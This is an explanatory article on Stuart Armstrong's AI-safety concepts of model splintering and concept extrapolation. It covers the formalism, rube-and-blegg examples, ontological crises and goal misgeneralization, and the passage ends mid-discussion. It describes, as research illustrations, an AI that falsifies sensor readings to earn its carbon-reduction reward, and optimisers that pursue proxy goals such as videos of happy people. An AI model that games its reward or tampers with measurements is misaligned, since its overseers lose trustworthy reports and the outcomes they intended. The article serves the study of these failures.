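# Model splintering and concept extrapolation

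## How a goal's concepts can come apart in new situations

Model splintering is a problem in artificial intelligence (AI) safety that occurs when a system moves from one imperfect model of the world to another and the old model's features or concepts break down. A goal that depends on those concepts may then stop making sense or have several possible meanings. The proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, extends a feature or concept from the model or situation where it was defined to a new one. Both ideas come from Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher formerly at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

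*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example of a concept whose features stopped occurring together. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together, and the heart was the easiest to check. Medicine then advanced until a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking around the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Most people now mean brain death by "death", and the definition will have to change again if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains.

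### Features, labels and rewards

A world model is the description of the world that a system uses to predict events and to plan. It contains features, which are properties such as colour, pressure or "is smiling", and expectations about how those features vary together. A feature can be true or false, or it can take a value, such as a temperature. It may also have no sensible value for some things, as with "the height of white light", an example from *Technical model refinement formalism*, a post that sets out some of the mathematics of splintering. The ideal gas laws are a small world model that can be used to calculate a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount.

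The features a model contains depend partly on what its user wants to do. A wandering doctor may divide rocks into those that are in the way and those that are not, while a geologist has many categories for rocks and probably few for illnesses. Armstrong uses this comparison in the more recent *Value generalisation theory of change* to argue that features belong to an agent's model and not necessarily to the underlying reality.

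Most AI systems today learn from examples, called training data. In the simplest case, each example has a label, which is the answer the system should learn to give, such as "collapsed lung" for a chest X-ray. A system that learns to assign labels is called a classifier. Other systems learn to act. Their designers supply a reward function, which scores outcomes, and training produces a policy, which chooses an action in each situation.

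A model trained on examples can learn a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Franklin and colleagues cite a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. It was useless for diagnosis because patients with drains have already been diagnosed.

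### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong often illustrates splintering with a toy example from *Disguised Queries*, an essay on the meaning of words by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque, and nearly all of them glow faintly in the dark. "Rubes" are red, cube-shaped, smooth, hard and slightly translucent, and almost none of them glow. When a purple egg arrives, the worker still calls it a blegg because it has all the other features of one.

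The factory sorts the objects because bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium. Even this does not settle what a blegg is, because about 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium. Such an object should go in the rube bin, but someone who wants to guess whether it glows should still treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that "is it a blegg?" can stand for different questions on different occasions.

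Suppose an AI has learned to sort rubes from bleggs using thousands of examples. In every example, the rubes were red, smooth, dark cubes and the bleggs were blue, furred, glowing eggs. The AI is then given a red furred cube. If it learned to sort by colour or shape, it will classify the cube as a rube, but if it learned to sort by texture, it will classify it as a blegg. Each of these rules was right on every training example, so the training data give the AI no reason to prefer one over another.

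Four features that each take two values allow sixteen kinds of object, but the training data contain only two of them. A sorting rule can classify each of the other fourteen kinds as a rube or a blegg, so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different rules fit the data perfectly. Adding more ordinary rubes and bleggs to the data would not eliminate any of these rules.

In practice a learning algorithm settles on a rule, usually because it favours simple ones. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The easiest difference to learn is between white and green backgrounds. A classifier that relies on it will fail when either animal appears in a new habitat, and testing it on more pictures like the original ones would not reveal this.

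### When the concept is a goal

Putting a cube in the wrong bin does little harm, but the same gap matters far more when the concept describes something a powerful AI is trying to bring about. Suppose designers want an AI to make people happy, so they train it on videos of happy people. One reward function that fits the videos gives a high score when people are happy, while another does so when there are more videos of happy people. A superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, might adopt the second and fill the universe with such videos.

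Many other reward functions would fit the same data, but Armstrong expects the simplest to fall into two rough groups, those that refer to the video feed and those that refer to the people in front of the camera. The designers' intended goal fits the training data, but the data don't distinguish it from the others. Armstrong would therefore count it as a good success if the system produced "make people happy" as one of its candidates, even if no one had yet worked out how it should choose among them.

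A system that correctly aimed at people and not at videos would still have to work out what happiness is. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a label for a bundle of correlated features. Happy people tend to feel that life is good, smile, report being happy in surveys, and have certain chemicals in their brains. They are also biological beings with a continuous identity, which is usually too obvious to mention. Some of these features can be present without the others. Someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling. Someone with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, lacks part of the usual continuity. A short program that prints "I am happy" forever has only one of the features, the report of being happy.

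If a word only has to describe the world, we can handle such cases by stretching it or coining a new one, whichever is more useful. The choice matters more when the word is part of a goal. If we decide that people with amnesia do not have "true" happiness, we allow the AI to sacrifice their happiness freely for its other aims.

### Four terms

Armstrong and a regular collaborator, Rebecca Gorman, at first grouped several ideas together under "model splintering" and later separated them into four:

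- Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts when a system moves from one imperfect world model to another.
- Value splintering, or reward splintering, is model splintering that leaves a value, goal or reward function invalid or ambiguous.
- Concept extrapolation is the extension of a feature or concept from the model or situation where it was defined to a new one.
- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation where the concept is a value, a goal or a reward function.

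Concept extrapolation addresses model splintering, and value extrapolation addresses value splintering. Every case of value splintering is also a case of model splintering, but a model can splinter while the goal stays intact.

*Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that receives a reward whenever a user clicks a button to report being happy with an interaction. Later the AI adds a new feature to its model, whether the user smiled, and finds that smiles and happy clicks almost always coincide in its training data. The feature behind the reward has now split, since the reward might be for clicks, smiles or some mixture of them. The reward itself has not yet splintered, because whatever increases clicks also increases smiles. It splinters only when the AI meets cases where the two diverge, such as a smiling user who leaves before reaching the button, or a bored user who clicks at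 random.

A system's own actions can also cause the divergence. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI tasked with reducing carbon emissions, whose reward depends on carbon dioxide readings from a network of sensors. As long as the AI cannot interfere with the sensors, lower readings mean less carbon dioxide. Once it can falsify the readings, it can get the reward without reducing carbon dioxide.

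Published accounts differ slightly. Franklin and colleagues describe model splintering as a change in the environment, whereas the definition above describes it as a change of model. The two changes usually occur together, because a new technology or ability calls for a new model. But the clicks and smiles example suggests that the definition based on models is better, since the first split there occurred when the AI looked again at data it already had.

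### Why Armstrong studies the step between models

Armstrong introduced model splintering in an August 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and later made it the main focus of a start-up, Aligned AI. Armstrong's latest writing on the subject uses "value generalisation" to mean much the same as value extrapolation.

A similar, older problem is the ontological crisis, in which an agent's improved world model no longer contains the terms of its goal. Armstrong studies the step from one imperfect model to the next, rather than asking what a goal would mean in an ideal model of reality and designing an AI to approach that ideal. He does so mainly because people have only ever stated goals in imperfect models. "Save lives" and "make money" refer to features of a model. Nobody can define "human" or "suffering" for every possible future, let alone in terms of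 atoms or quantum fields. Yet "prevent human suffering" still has meaning, because people know what it means in typical situations and have some intuition about how to extend it to new ones. Armstrong wants an AI to be able to extend goals in this way.

Physics has advanced in a similar way. The van der Waals equation describes gases better than the ideal gas laws do, and general relativity improved on Newtonian mechanics. Physicists made both improvements without a final theory to measure them against. Working models also have gaps. The ideal gas laws give the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume and amount, but they do not give its pressure from its volume alone. *Technical model refinement formalism* allows such gaps because it may be unrealistic to expect a complete set of probabilities from a real model.

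Another reason is that AI systems are becoming more capable. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong discusses AI researcher Nate Soares's concern that capabilities may at some point become much easier to generalise than values or goals. Armstrong suggests thinking of a gain in capability as a change, and presumably an improvement, in the system's world model. If the model changes but the goal keeps its original naive definition, he expects the result to "go hideously wrong". If the goal changes along with the model, this solves part of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values.

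Armstrong has also suggested that imperfect methods may be more useful when the aim is to manage transitions between models. A method that safely preserves a goal through one change of model may do the same at the next, and two partial methods may succeed together where each would fail alone. In the usual picture, an alignment method is like a dam holding back the AI's growing power, so a single crack is enough for failure, and two leaky methods together hold back little more than either one alone.

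Armstrong offered this only as an observation about how the approaches differ, and did not argue that concept extrapolation is necessary, sufficient or even useful. This reason seems less persuasive than the other two. Errors could accumulate from one transition to the next, and Armstrong himself later predicted that an optimising AI will seek out the unusual cases where its nominal score and the desired result don't match.

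### The tasks for an AI system

To handle splintering, a system first has to notice that the concept has split. It can easily miss this, because a sorter with a single rule will put the red furred cube in one of the bins without flagging a problem. The system then has to list the ways the concept could extend to the new situation. Each extension that fits all the training data is a candidate extrapolation. Sorting by colour and sorting by texture are two possible extrapolations for the cube, and happy people and more videos are two for the AI that learned from videos.

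Once the system has the candidates, it can act cautiously by doing something acceptable under several of them. A sorter, for example, might set the cube aside. The system can also ask a person which candidate they meant, or choose one itself based on what people would want from such a choice, such as simplicity or consistency with their other values.

People already do much of this. Franklin and colleagues observe that a significant part of parliaments' legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise. Armstrong gives the example of a well-behaved child who discovers, typically in early adolescence, that "lawful" and "good" are not the same, and has to work out how to behave. Armstrong's work has mostly been on listing the candidates, which has to happen before choosing among them. For some concepts, such as "liberty", there may be no unambiguous choice.

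## Model splintering defined

Armstrong's definition of splintering, from August 2020, covers both the red furred cube and the falsified carbon dioxide readings. Under this definition, a reward survives the change from an old model of the world to a better one if there is exactly one reasonable way to carry it over. If there is no reasonable way, or more than one, the reward has splintered.

​ ​

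​ ​

### Models

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, the situations where the model is valid. Q is a probability distribution over those environments, which gives, for example, how likely a red object is to be a cube.

A model of a single object in the rube factory might have four features: colour, shape, texture and glow. Each feature has two possible values, for a total of eight. In the formalism, a world is any list that marks each of the eight as true or false, so there are 2⁸, or 256, worlds. Most of them are useless here because in them the object is, say, both red and blue, or has no shape. Armstrong keeps such worlds available because some features can take several values at once, as white light has several frequencies, and others sometimes take none. Choosing E removes the worlds that a particular model doesn't need,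 which here leaves the sixteen kinds of object from the earlier example. A model of the training data alone would have only two, the ordinary rube and the ordinary blegg.

The features have labels but no built-in meaning. Temperature and the frequency of a light are identical as sets, because both range over the positive numbers. Most of the meaning comes from Q. If four features obey the ideal gas laws under Q, that rules out most of the things they could stand for, whatever their labels.

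### Refinements

A new model, M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, may use different features and cover more environments than the old one. To compare the two, Armstrong uses a map q, which sends each environment in a subset E∗₀ of the new environments to the old environment it corresponds to. Every old environment must have at least one counterpart in E∗₀ and can have several, so the new model still covers everything the old one did. New environments outside E∗₀ have no counterpart in the old model.

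The map also translates the new model's predictions into the old model's terms. Let A and B be two sets of old environments, and let q⁻¹(A) be all the new environments that q sends into A. The translated probability of A given B is

Q∗₀(A | B) = Q∗(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)).

M∗ is a refinement of M if these translated predictions are at least as good as M's own. Armstrong judges the predictions by an unspecified mix of accuracy and simplicity.

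The move from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation is a refinement. The ideal law is PV = ncT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and c is the gas constant. (Physicists write the constant as R, but R stands for a reward here.) The van der Waals equation is

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = ncT.

Its two new features are a, which describes how strongly the gas's molecules attract one another, and b, which describes how much room they take up. E∗₀ contains the gases thin enough that neither feature matters much, and q discards a and b. Thin helium and thin carbon dioxide with the same pressure, volume, amount and temperature therefore correspond to the same environment in the old model.

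For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar, and the van der Waals equation, with textbook values of a and b, gives 0.994 bar. In a one-litre container, they give 24.9 and 22.4 bar. The two models agree closely where the old model, the ideal gas law, was valid, and differ by about a tenth in the smaller container.

Other refinements change less. Someone predicting how light bends in glass might use the sine of the beam's angle instead of the angle itself, which improves Q without changing the environments. Extending Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the rest of the solar system adds environments but no features. On AXRP, Armstrong placed all such changes on a continuum from a new coat of paint on a car to a complete change in how an agent describes reality.

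### Carrying a reward to the new model

Suppose designers have defined a reward R on the old environments. A refactoring of R is a reward R∗ on the new environments that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀.

A reward for raising a gas's temperature has an obvious refactoring in the van der Waals model, because temperature is still one of the features. In the ideal model, however, temperature always equals PV/nc, so an AI that learned its reward from examples of thin gases could have learned either quantity. The two differ in the van der Waals model, where the carbon dioxide in the one-litre container has a temperature of 300 kelvin but a PV/nc of only about 270.

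The ambiguity is more serious in the rube factory. Suppose an environment is the contents of a whole factory and the reward is the number of rubes in it. The training factories contain only ordinary rubes and bleggs, while the new model also covers factories with mixed objects. In a training factory with ten rubes, counting the red objects and counting the smooth objects both give ten. Both counts are refactorings of the original reward. If someone adds one red furred cube, the red count rises to eleven while the smooth count stays at ten.

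There are many more refactorings than these two. An object could score points for each of four features: being red, being smooth, being a cube and being dark. Each feature has a weight in points, and the four weights add up to one. An ordinary rube has all four features and scores one, and an ordinary blegg has none and scores zero, so the total for any training factory is the number of rubes, whatever the weights are. If the new cube is dark, it lacks only smoothness, so it scores one minus the weight on smoothness.

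| Reward | Ten ordinary rubes | With one red furred cube added |
|---|---|---|
| Number of red things | 10 | 11 |
| Number of smooth things | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of ¼ on each of the four features | 10 | 10.75 |
| Weight of −5 on smooth and 2 on each of the others | 10 | 16 |

The last row fits the training data as well as the others, but it makes a furred cube worth six ordinary rubes. An AI that maximised it would try to make as many furred cubes as possible. Designers could also reward the AI for keeping the old features together, giving it less reason to create such objects.

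### Natural refactorings

Refactoring alone is too permissive to define splintering. The condition applies only to environments in E∗₀, because q does not cover any others, so R∗ can take any value elsewhere. Suppose the training factories never held more than ten rubes and a new factory holds eleven, the last an exact copy of one of the others. A reward that counts every rube except this copy agrees with R on all the training factories, so it is a refactoring. Someone could construct a similar exception for any new environment, so if splintering just meant having more than one refactoring, every reward would splinter whenever its model gained an environment.

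Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, those with a simple definition in the new model. "Count the red things" is simple, but the exemption needs a special clause about one object. If a reward depends on an object's momentum and momentum still makes sense in the new model, the natural refactoring keeps using momentum.

By definition, a refinement from M to M∗ splinters R if R does not have exactly one natural refactoring on M∗. In the factory, counting red things and counting smooth things are both natural refactorings, but they disagree about the furred cube, so the reward has splintered. A reward can also splinter because it has no natural refactoring. Armstrong said on AXRP that the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real extrapolation in modern physics, although some predictions based on them do, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will fall. An AI whose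 goal is to increase the amount of elemental fire would have no definite target.

### What counts as simple

Armstrong does not define "simple", and whether a reward splinters can depend on how simple a refactoring must be to count as natural. If only the very simplest counts, there will usually be just one natural refactoring, and rewards will almost never splinter. An ordinary learning algorithm does something close to this when it picks a rule for telling wolves from foxes. If any reward that counts a single feature is simple enough, the factory has four natural refactorings, and if weighted sums are too, it has infinitely many. The standard has to be loose enough to include the alternatives that matter and strict enough to exclude the exemption for one copy.

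Simplicity also depends on the features a model starts with. In a model that had "rube other than the copy" as a basic feature, the exemption would be as simple as "red" is for us. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem with "grue", an invented colour word whose meaning switches from green to blue at a certain time.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Armstrong whether models are always splintering. Filan's example was the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that is longer almost every day than it has ever been. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it to stay high forever, or to be high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. Armstrong agreed that models are always splintering and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but said that the number of useful and acceptable ones is not. Armstrong would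 ignore a sudden reversal unless something relevant had changed or the person's behaviour gave some hint of it.

By the 2020 definition, the reward has not splintered in this case, because a preference that reverses at a certain blockchain length is not simple. This seems more useful than Armstrong's reply, since an AI that treated every passing day as splintering could not tell when to stop and ask.

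The definition also needs some tolerance for error, because it requires a refactoring to match the old reward exactly and features in real data rarely do. In the earlier example, smiles and happy clicks almost always coincided, but an exact test would reject smiles as a candidate because of the few exceptions. In the rube factory, about twenty of a thousand ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium, so a count of palladium objects would exceed a count of red things by about twenty even if every rube contained palladium. An AI that learned from labels based on appearance would therefore discard the metal as a candidate, although the metal is the reason the factory sorts the objects. Allowing an error of a few per cent would keep it, but would also let in more features that match the labels by accident.

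The comparison between candidates also needs a tolerance. It would be odd to call the reward ambiguous because two natural refactorings differ by a trivial amount, or only in some very unusual environment.

### The rube in the display case

A reader's comment on Armstrong's original post provides a good test of naturalness. In the example, the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A machine that sorts rubes and bleggs should leave these two alone, even though they are ordinary examples. To do so, it has to extend its reward in a way that looks unnatural.

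Formally, this is almost the same as the exemption for the exact copy. If there are ten rubes on the conveyor belt and one in the display case, the machine should sort ten. Under the natural refactoring, all eleven count, so the machine would also take the rube out of the case.

One reply is that the exception looks unnatural only because the model has too few features. If the model included "on display", then "sort everything that is not on display" would be a simple rule and a second natural refactoring, alongside "sort everything". The reward would then count as splintered, and the machine could ask the manager. The commenter thought deferring to people in this way could solve the problem.

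Without such a feature, though, the model has only one natural refactoring, so it doesn't count as splintered under the definition. The machine would be confident and mistaken, with no reason to ask anyone. This was the commenter's main worry, and it is a limit of the definition, which covers only ambiguities among features the model already has.

### Checking from the training environment

An AI that keeps learning will change its model many times, and checking each change separately can miss splintering. Plain refactoring is transitive, so a refactoring of a refactoring is also a refactoring of the original reward, but natural refactoring is not. A reward can have exactly one natural refactoring at every step and still have several when we compare the last model with the first.

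Suppose the training factories contain only red cubes and blue eggs. The AI's first model has a single feature, colour, and its reward is the number of red things. The AI then moves to a wider world where objects can have any combination of colour and shape, but its second model still includes only colour. The only simple way to extend the reward is to keep counting red things. Next, the AI adds shape to its model. Removing the shapes from any environment in this third model gives an environment in the second, so the second reward determines the third everywhere. The reward still counts red things, and neither step has splintered it.

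If we compare the third model directly with the first, the only environments they share are the training factories, where everything red is a cube and everything blue is an egg. Counting red things and counting cubes are both simple rewards that fit those factories. But in a factory with ten red cubes and three blue cubes, counting red things gives ten and counting cubes gives thirteen, so the reward has splintered after all.

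The AI made its mistake at the first step, when it extended the reward in the only way its model could express, without any information about what its designers wanted in the wider world. At the second step, it treated this guess as if the designers had told it. The AI should therefore look for splintering by comparing each new model with a model of its training environment, where it got its information about the reward. This requires it to keep its training data, or at least a good description of it, for as long as it goes on learning.

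Tolerated errors can add up, which is another reason to check from the start. If the reward can drift by 2% at each step, ten steps that all pass could change it by about 20% in total.

### When a feature splinters

The same definition applies to features. A feature can be turned into a reward that is one when the feature has a certain value, or falls in a certain range, and zero otherwise. The feature splinters if that reward splinters.

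Mass in relativity is an example. In Newtonian mechanics, an object's mass is equal to its momentum divided by its velocity, and also to the force on it divided by its acceleration. In special relativity, these two ratios differ. For an object with a rest mass of one kilogram moving at 60% of the speed of light, momentum divided by velocity is 1.25 kilograms, while force divided by acceleration is about 1.95 kilograms if the force is in the direction of motion. At 300 metres per second, a little faster than an airliner, the two ratios and the rest mass agree to within about two parts in a trillion, so no everyday measurement could have shown a Newtonian physicist which of them "mass" referred to.

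Armstrong describes feature splintering as the lack of a single natural way to project the new environments back onto the old ones. Here, the fast object has no single Newtonian equivalent, because the equivalent could have a mass of 1, 1.25 or 1.95 kilograms.

Armstrong listed inertial mass as a case of feature splintering in 2020, but gave a different impression on AXRP. Filan asked whether there had been many ways to generalise such concepts to a relativistic universe. Armstrong answered "No, not really", but later added that physicists might have discarded other options. Physicists today nearly always use "mass" to mean rest mass, which makes rest mass look like the only real successor to the older concept. Whether the concept splintered depends on how simple an alternative has to be to count.

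### Generalised models

A refinement always goes from one model to another that is at least as good. Armstrong later broadened the formalism into generalised models, which allow other kinds of link. This version drops the set E, since Q can give a probability of zero to every world outside it. It also replaces the map q with a relation r, which can link any world in one model to any number of worlds in the other. The models and relations form a category, a mathematical structure of objects and links between them, called morphisms, that can be chained together.

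In a perfect morphism, the two models' probabilities are fully consistent. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides, gives the condition as follows. Let A be any set of worlds in the first model, and let r(A) be all the worlds in the second model that r links to A. Then

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)),

and the same must hold in the other direction. We can picture probability flowing along the links. Everything that flows out of A has to arrive somewhere in r(A), which may also receive some from elsewhere. When the condition holds, there is an underlying model that has the features of both, and each of the two is an accurate partial view of it.

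Many important changes in science do not meet this condition. *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) points out that there is no perfect morphism between the ideal gas laws and a model of atoms bouncing around, because the gas laws are only an approximation and ignore molar mass. The move from Newtonian mechanics to relativity was similar. *Generalised models*, another post in the series, says physicists realised that the two theories were roughly equivalent at low energies and that relativity was more accurate overall where they differed.

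Armstrong therefore allows imperfect morphisms, which meet weaker conditions. One of these conditions requires only that every world with a non-zero probability in either model is linked to at least one such world in the other. *Generalised models* also defines a length, L(r), which measures how far a morphism r is from being perfect. It is the smallest total change to the two sets of probabilities that would make them consistent, and it is zero only for a perfect morphism. Suppose one model gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow and another gives 20%, and r links rain to rain and dry weather to dry weather. Making them agree requires changing the probability of rain by 0.1 and the probability of dry weather by 0.1, so L(r) is 0.2.

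Armstrong suggests using the length L(r) to measure how severe a change of ontology is in practice. L(r) depends on how much the two models' predictions differ and on the probability each model assigns to the situations where they differ. It doesn't depend on how differently the models describe the world, so it can be zero even when their concepts are entirely different.

This measure has a serious weakness as a warning that a goal has become ambiguous. Suppose a new model of the rube factory is the same as the old one except that it gives furred cubes a probability of one in a million. The length is then only about two in a million, but the reward is as ambiguous for those cubes as if they were common. This ambiguity matters because an AI that could gain by making furred cubes would soon make them common.

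A second measure from *Generalised models* is more relevant to splintering because it captures how strongly a model's features depend on one another. It is the sum of the entropies of the individual features (the uncertainty about each one's value, in bits) minus the entropy of all the features together. It comes to about 3.08 bits for the post's small gas model, where pressure and volume are whole numbers from one to four and temperature is their product.

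The same calculation works for the rube factory. If half the training objects are rubes and half are bleggs, each of the four features has an entropy of one bit. But any one feature determines the others, so their joint entropy is also one bit, and the measure is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. If all sixteen kinds of object are equally common, the features are independent and the measure is zero. However, the measure depends on how someone lists the features. Adding the gas's temperature a second time under another name raises it by another 3.08 bits, although the model makes the same predictions.

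### Whether the formalism is useful

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), a post by a category theorist, concluded that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms, without which category theory can do little. Part of the problem is that r specifies only whether two worlds are compatible, while the models are probabilistic. The post suggests replacing r with a joint probability distribution over both models' worlds, from which one could recover each model's own distribution.

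Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities in light of evidence, poses another problem. When an agent learns that a room is empty, it removes the worlds where someone is in it. Those worlds had some probability in the old model but have no counterpart in the new one, so the update satisfies none of Armstrong's conditions. Armstrong avoids this by defining updates through the reverse relation, from the new model to the old. The critic took the example as a sign that none of the conditions captures the relationship that matters.

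The critic still thought the project worthwhile. With the right morphisms, a guarantee that a method updates a model safely would be a theorem about the category, as would a proof that the method must sometimes fail.

The post also praises Armstrong for recording only a model's predictions and not the equations behind them, since writing down equations would require an arbitrary choice of notation. But leaving out the equations creates a problem for the definition of splintering, because whether a refactoring is natural depends on how simply it can be stated, and that depends on notation. If a reward that counts red cubes and one that exempts a single copy fit the training data equally well, we have to distinguish them by which is easier to express. The broader formalism provides less information about this than the original one.

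Armstrong acknowledged a related gap. In the slides, he asked for a system that can easily represent any model and makes the transitions between models understandable. He rated generalised models well on changes of environment, but listed features and improvements to Q as poorly integrated, and said that transitions were therefore still not so easy to understand.

By 2022 Armstrong had doubts about the whole construction, saying on AXRP that it "may be too general" because one can easily build toy examples in it where concept extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. Armstrong had developed it mainly to be sure that a single framework could describe every change of ontology, including the strangest ones. In Armstrong's view, experiments would have to show whether it is useful as more than a thinking tool.

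## Splintering, distribution shift, goal misgeneralization and ontological crisis compared

Three other ideas in AI safety overlap substantially with splintering. Distribution shift is a change in the data a system receives. An ontological crisis results from a change in the concepts an agent's world model uses. Goal misgeneralization concerns the goal a trained policy turns out to pursue. A single event can involve all of them, but each can also occur without splintering.

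### Distribution shift

A distribution shift has occurred when P(x, y), the probability of meeting an input x whose correct label is y, differs between training and use. Whether a shift has occurred depends only on the data, not on the system. Suppose a conveyor belt carried equal numbers of rubes and bleggs during training and now carries nine rubes for every blegg. The distribution has shifted, even if every object is ordinary and the sorter never makes a mistake.

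According to *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), splintering between the training and test environments results in a distribution shift. But the rubes show that a distribution shift can occur without splintering, because it can leave every concept intact.

### Ontological crisis

An agent's goal may refer to states or objects in its ontology, which is its model of what exists. If the agent later replaces that ontology, the goal may not be well defined in the new one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined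 objects, its new ontology may not contain them.

De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. The agent values a new state s at U(φ(s)), where U is the old utility function. Armstrong's refactoring uses the same construction, with q in place of φ. De Blanc's φ covers every new state, and the difficulty is finding it. Armstrong instead takes q as given and asks how to extend the reward to environments that q does not cover.

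To find the map between the old and new models, de Blanc adds a second map in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other. The procedure translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the outcome of an action, and translates that prediction back. The translated prediction should match the new model's own. The procedure repeats this comparison in the other direction, and also compares what each model expects the agent to see.

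De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs matched each end and the location beside it with their old counterparts, and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old inner locations. The goal therefore became standing at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

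The same map does less well with a slightly different goal. Suppose the agent wanted to stand at the third location from the left, which in a corridor of four is also the second from the right. In a corridor of five, these are different locations, and De Blanc's map gives the second from the right a utility of 1 and the third from the left about 0.5. In Armstrong's terms, this goal has splintered, because counting from either end is a simple way to extend it. The map still produces a single utility function, without indicating that there was another way to extend the goal.

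An agent can avoid an ontological crisis if its goal refers only to its own inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the ontology changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, has such a goal because it maximizes a reward signal that it receives as input. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

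### Goal misgeneralization

Let R be the reward that designers use in training, π the policy that training produces, and πᴿ a policy that maximises R. Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is some other reward R′ such that

- in the training environments, π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ;
- in the new environments, π ≈ πᴿ′, but πᴿ′ ≉ πᴿ.

The agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ everywhere, but like a maximiser of R only in training.

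Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in trained agents, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that scores. The experimenters trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Here R is getting the coin and R′ is getting to the right.

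Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that the original agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so it was probably hitting coins by accident. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. Aligned AI later used the same game to test its method.

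The CoinRun agent learned two wrong goals from the same training. Its actor, which chooses actions, learned to move right, while its critic, which estimates future reward, learned to value the end wall. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

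### Wrong goals, lost abilities and wrong rewards

A system can also fail in a new situation because it no longer acts competently. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learns to do so by following an expert bot. If the experimenters turn its view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. If they replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully follows it and collects repeated penalties, even though it can observe its own rewards. This does more harm than getting stuck, since doing nothing would have scored about zero.

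Langosco and colleagues tell the two failures apart by asking whether a system's behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed set of reactions. They tested this on simulated paths through a small grid. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was over 99.9% for a path to the wrong destination and about 7% for one produced by a mostly random policy. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires goal-directed behaviour and a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define "low". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, scoring agents on both the true goal and the suspected proxy. An agent that does badly on the true goal but well on the proxy has kept its abilities.

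The difference affects which remedies work. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), making a system better at predicting the results of its actions could worsen goal misgeneralization, because a system that plans with a biased reward would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Armstrong similarly worries about a world model that improves while the goal keeps its old definition.

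Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming. According to Shah and colleagues, the feedback in specification gaming is incorrect, while in goal misgeneralization it is correct but consistent with several goals. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the policy scores on the designers' reward. A policy that exploits a badly written reward scores highly on it, while a policy with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly.

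Splintering can occur in both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. For example, the AI that falsifies its carbon dioxide readings is gaming its specification, because it scores highly on the reward as written, but that reward has also splintered.

### Whether splintering requires a change of model

Armstrong's 2020 post treated splintering as closely connected to distribution shift. A long comment on the post, apparently by Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), argued that the link is weak. The commenter imagined a classifier for small colour pictures of cats and dogs. Its features are every possible picture and the labels "cat" and "dog", and Q gives the probability of "cat" for each picture. Its training pictures show only black cats and white dogs, so it learns to tell them apart by colour.

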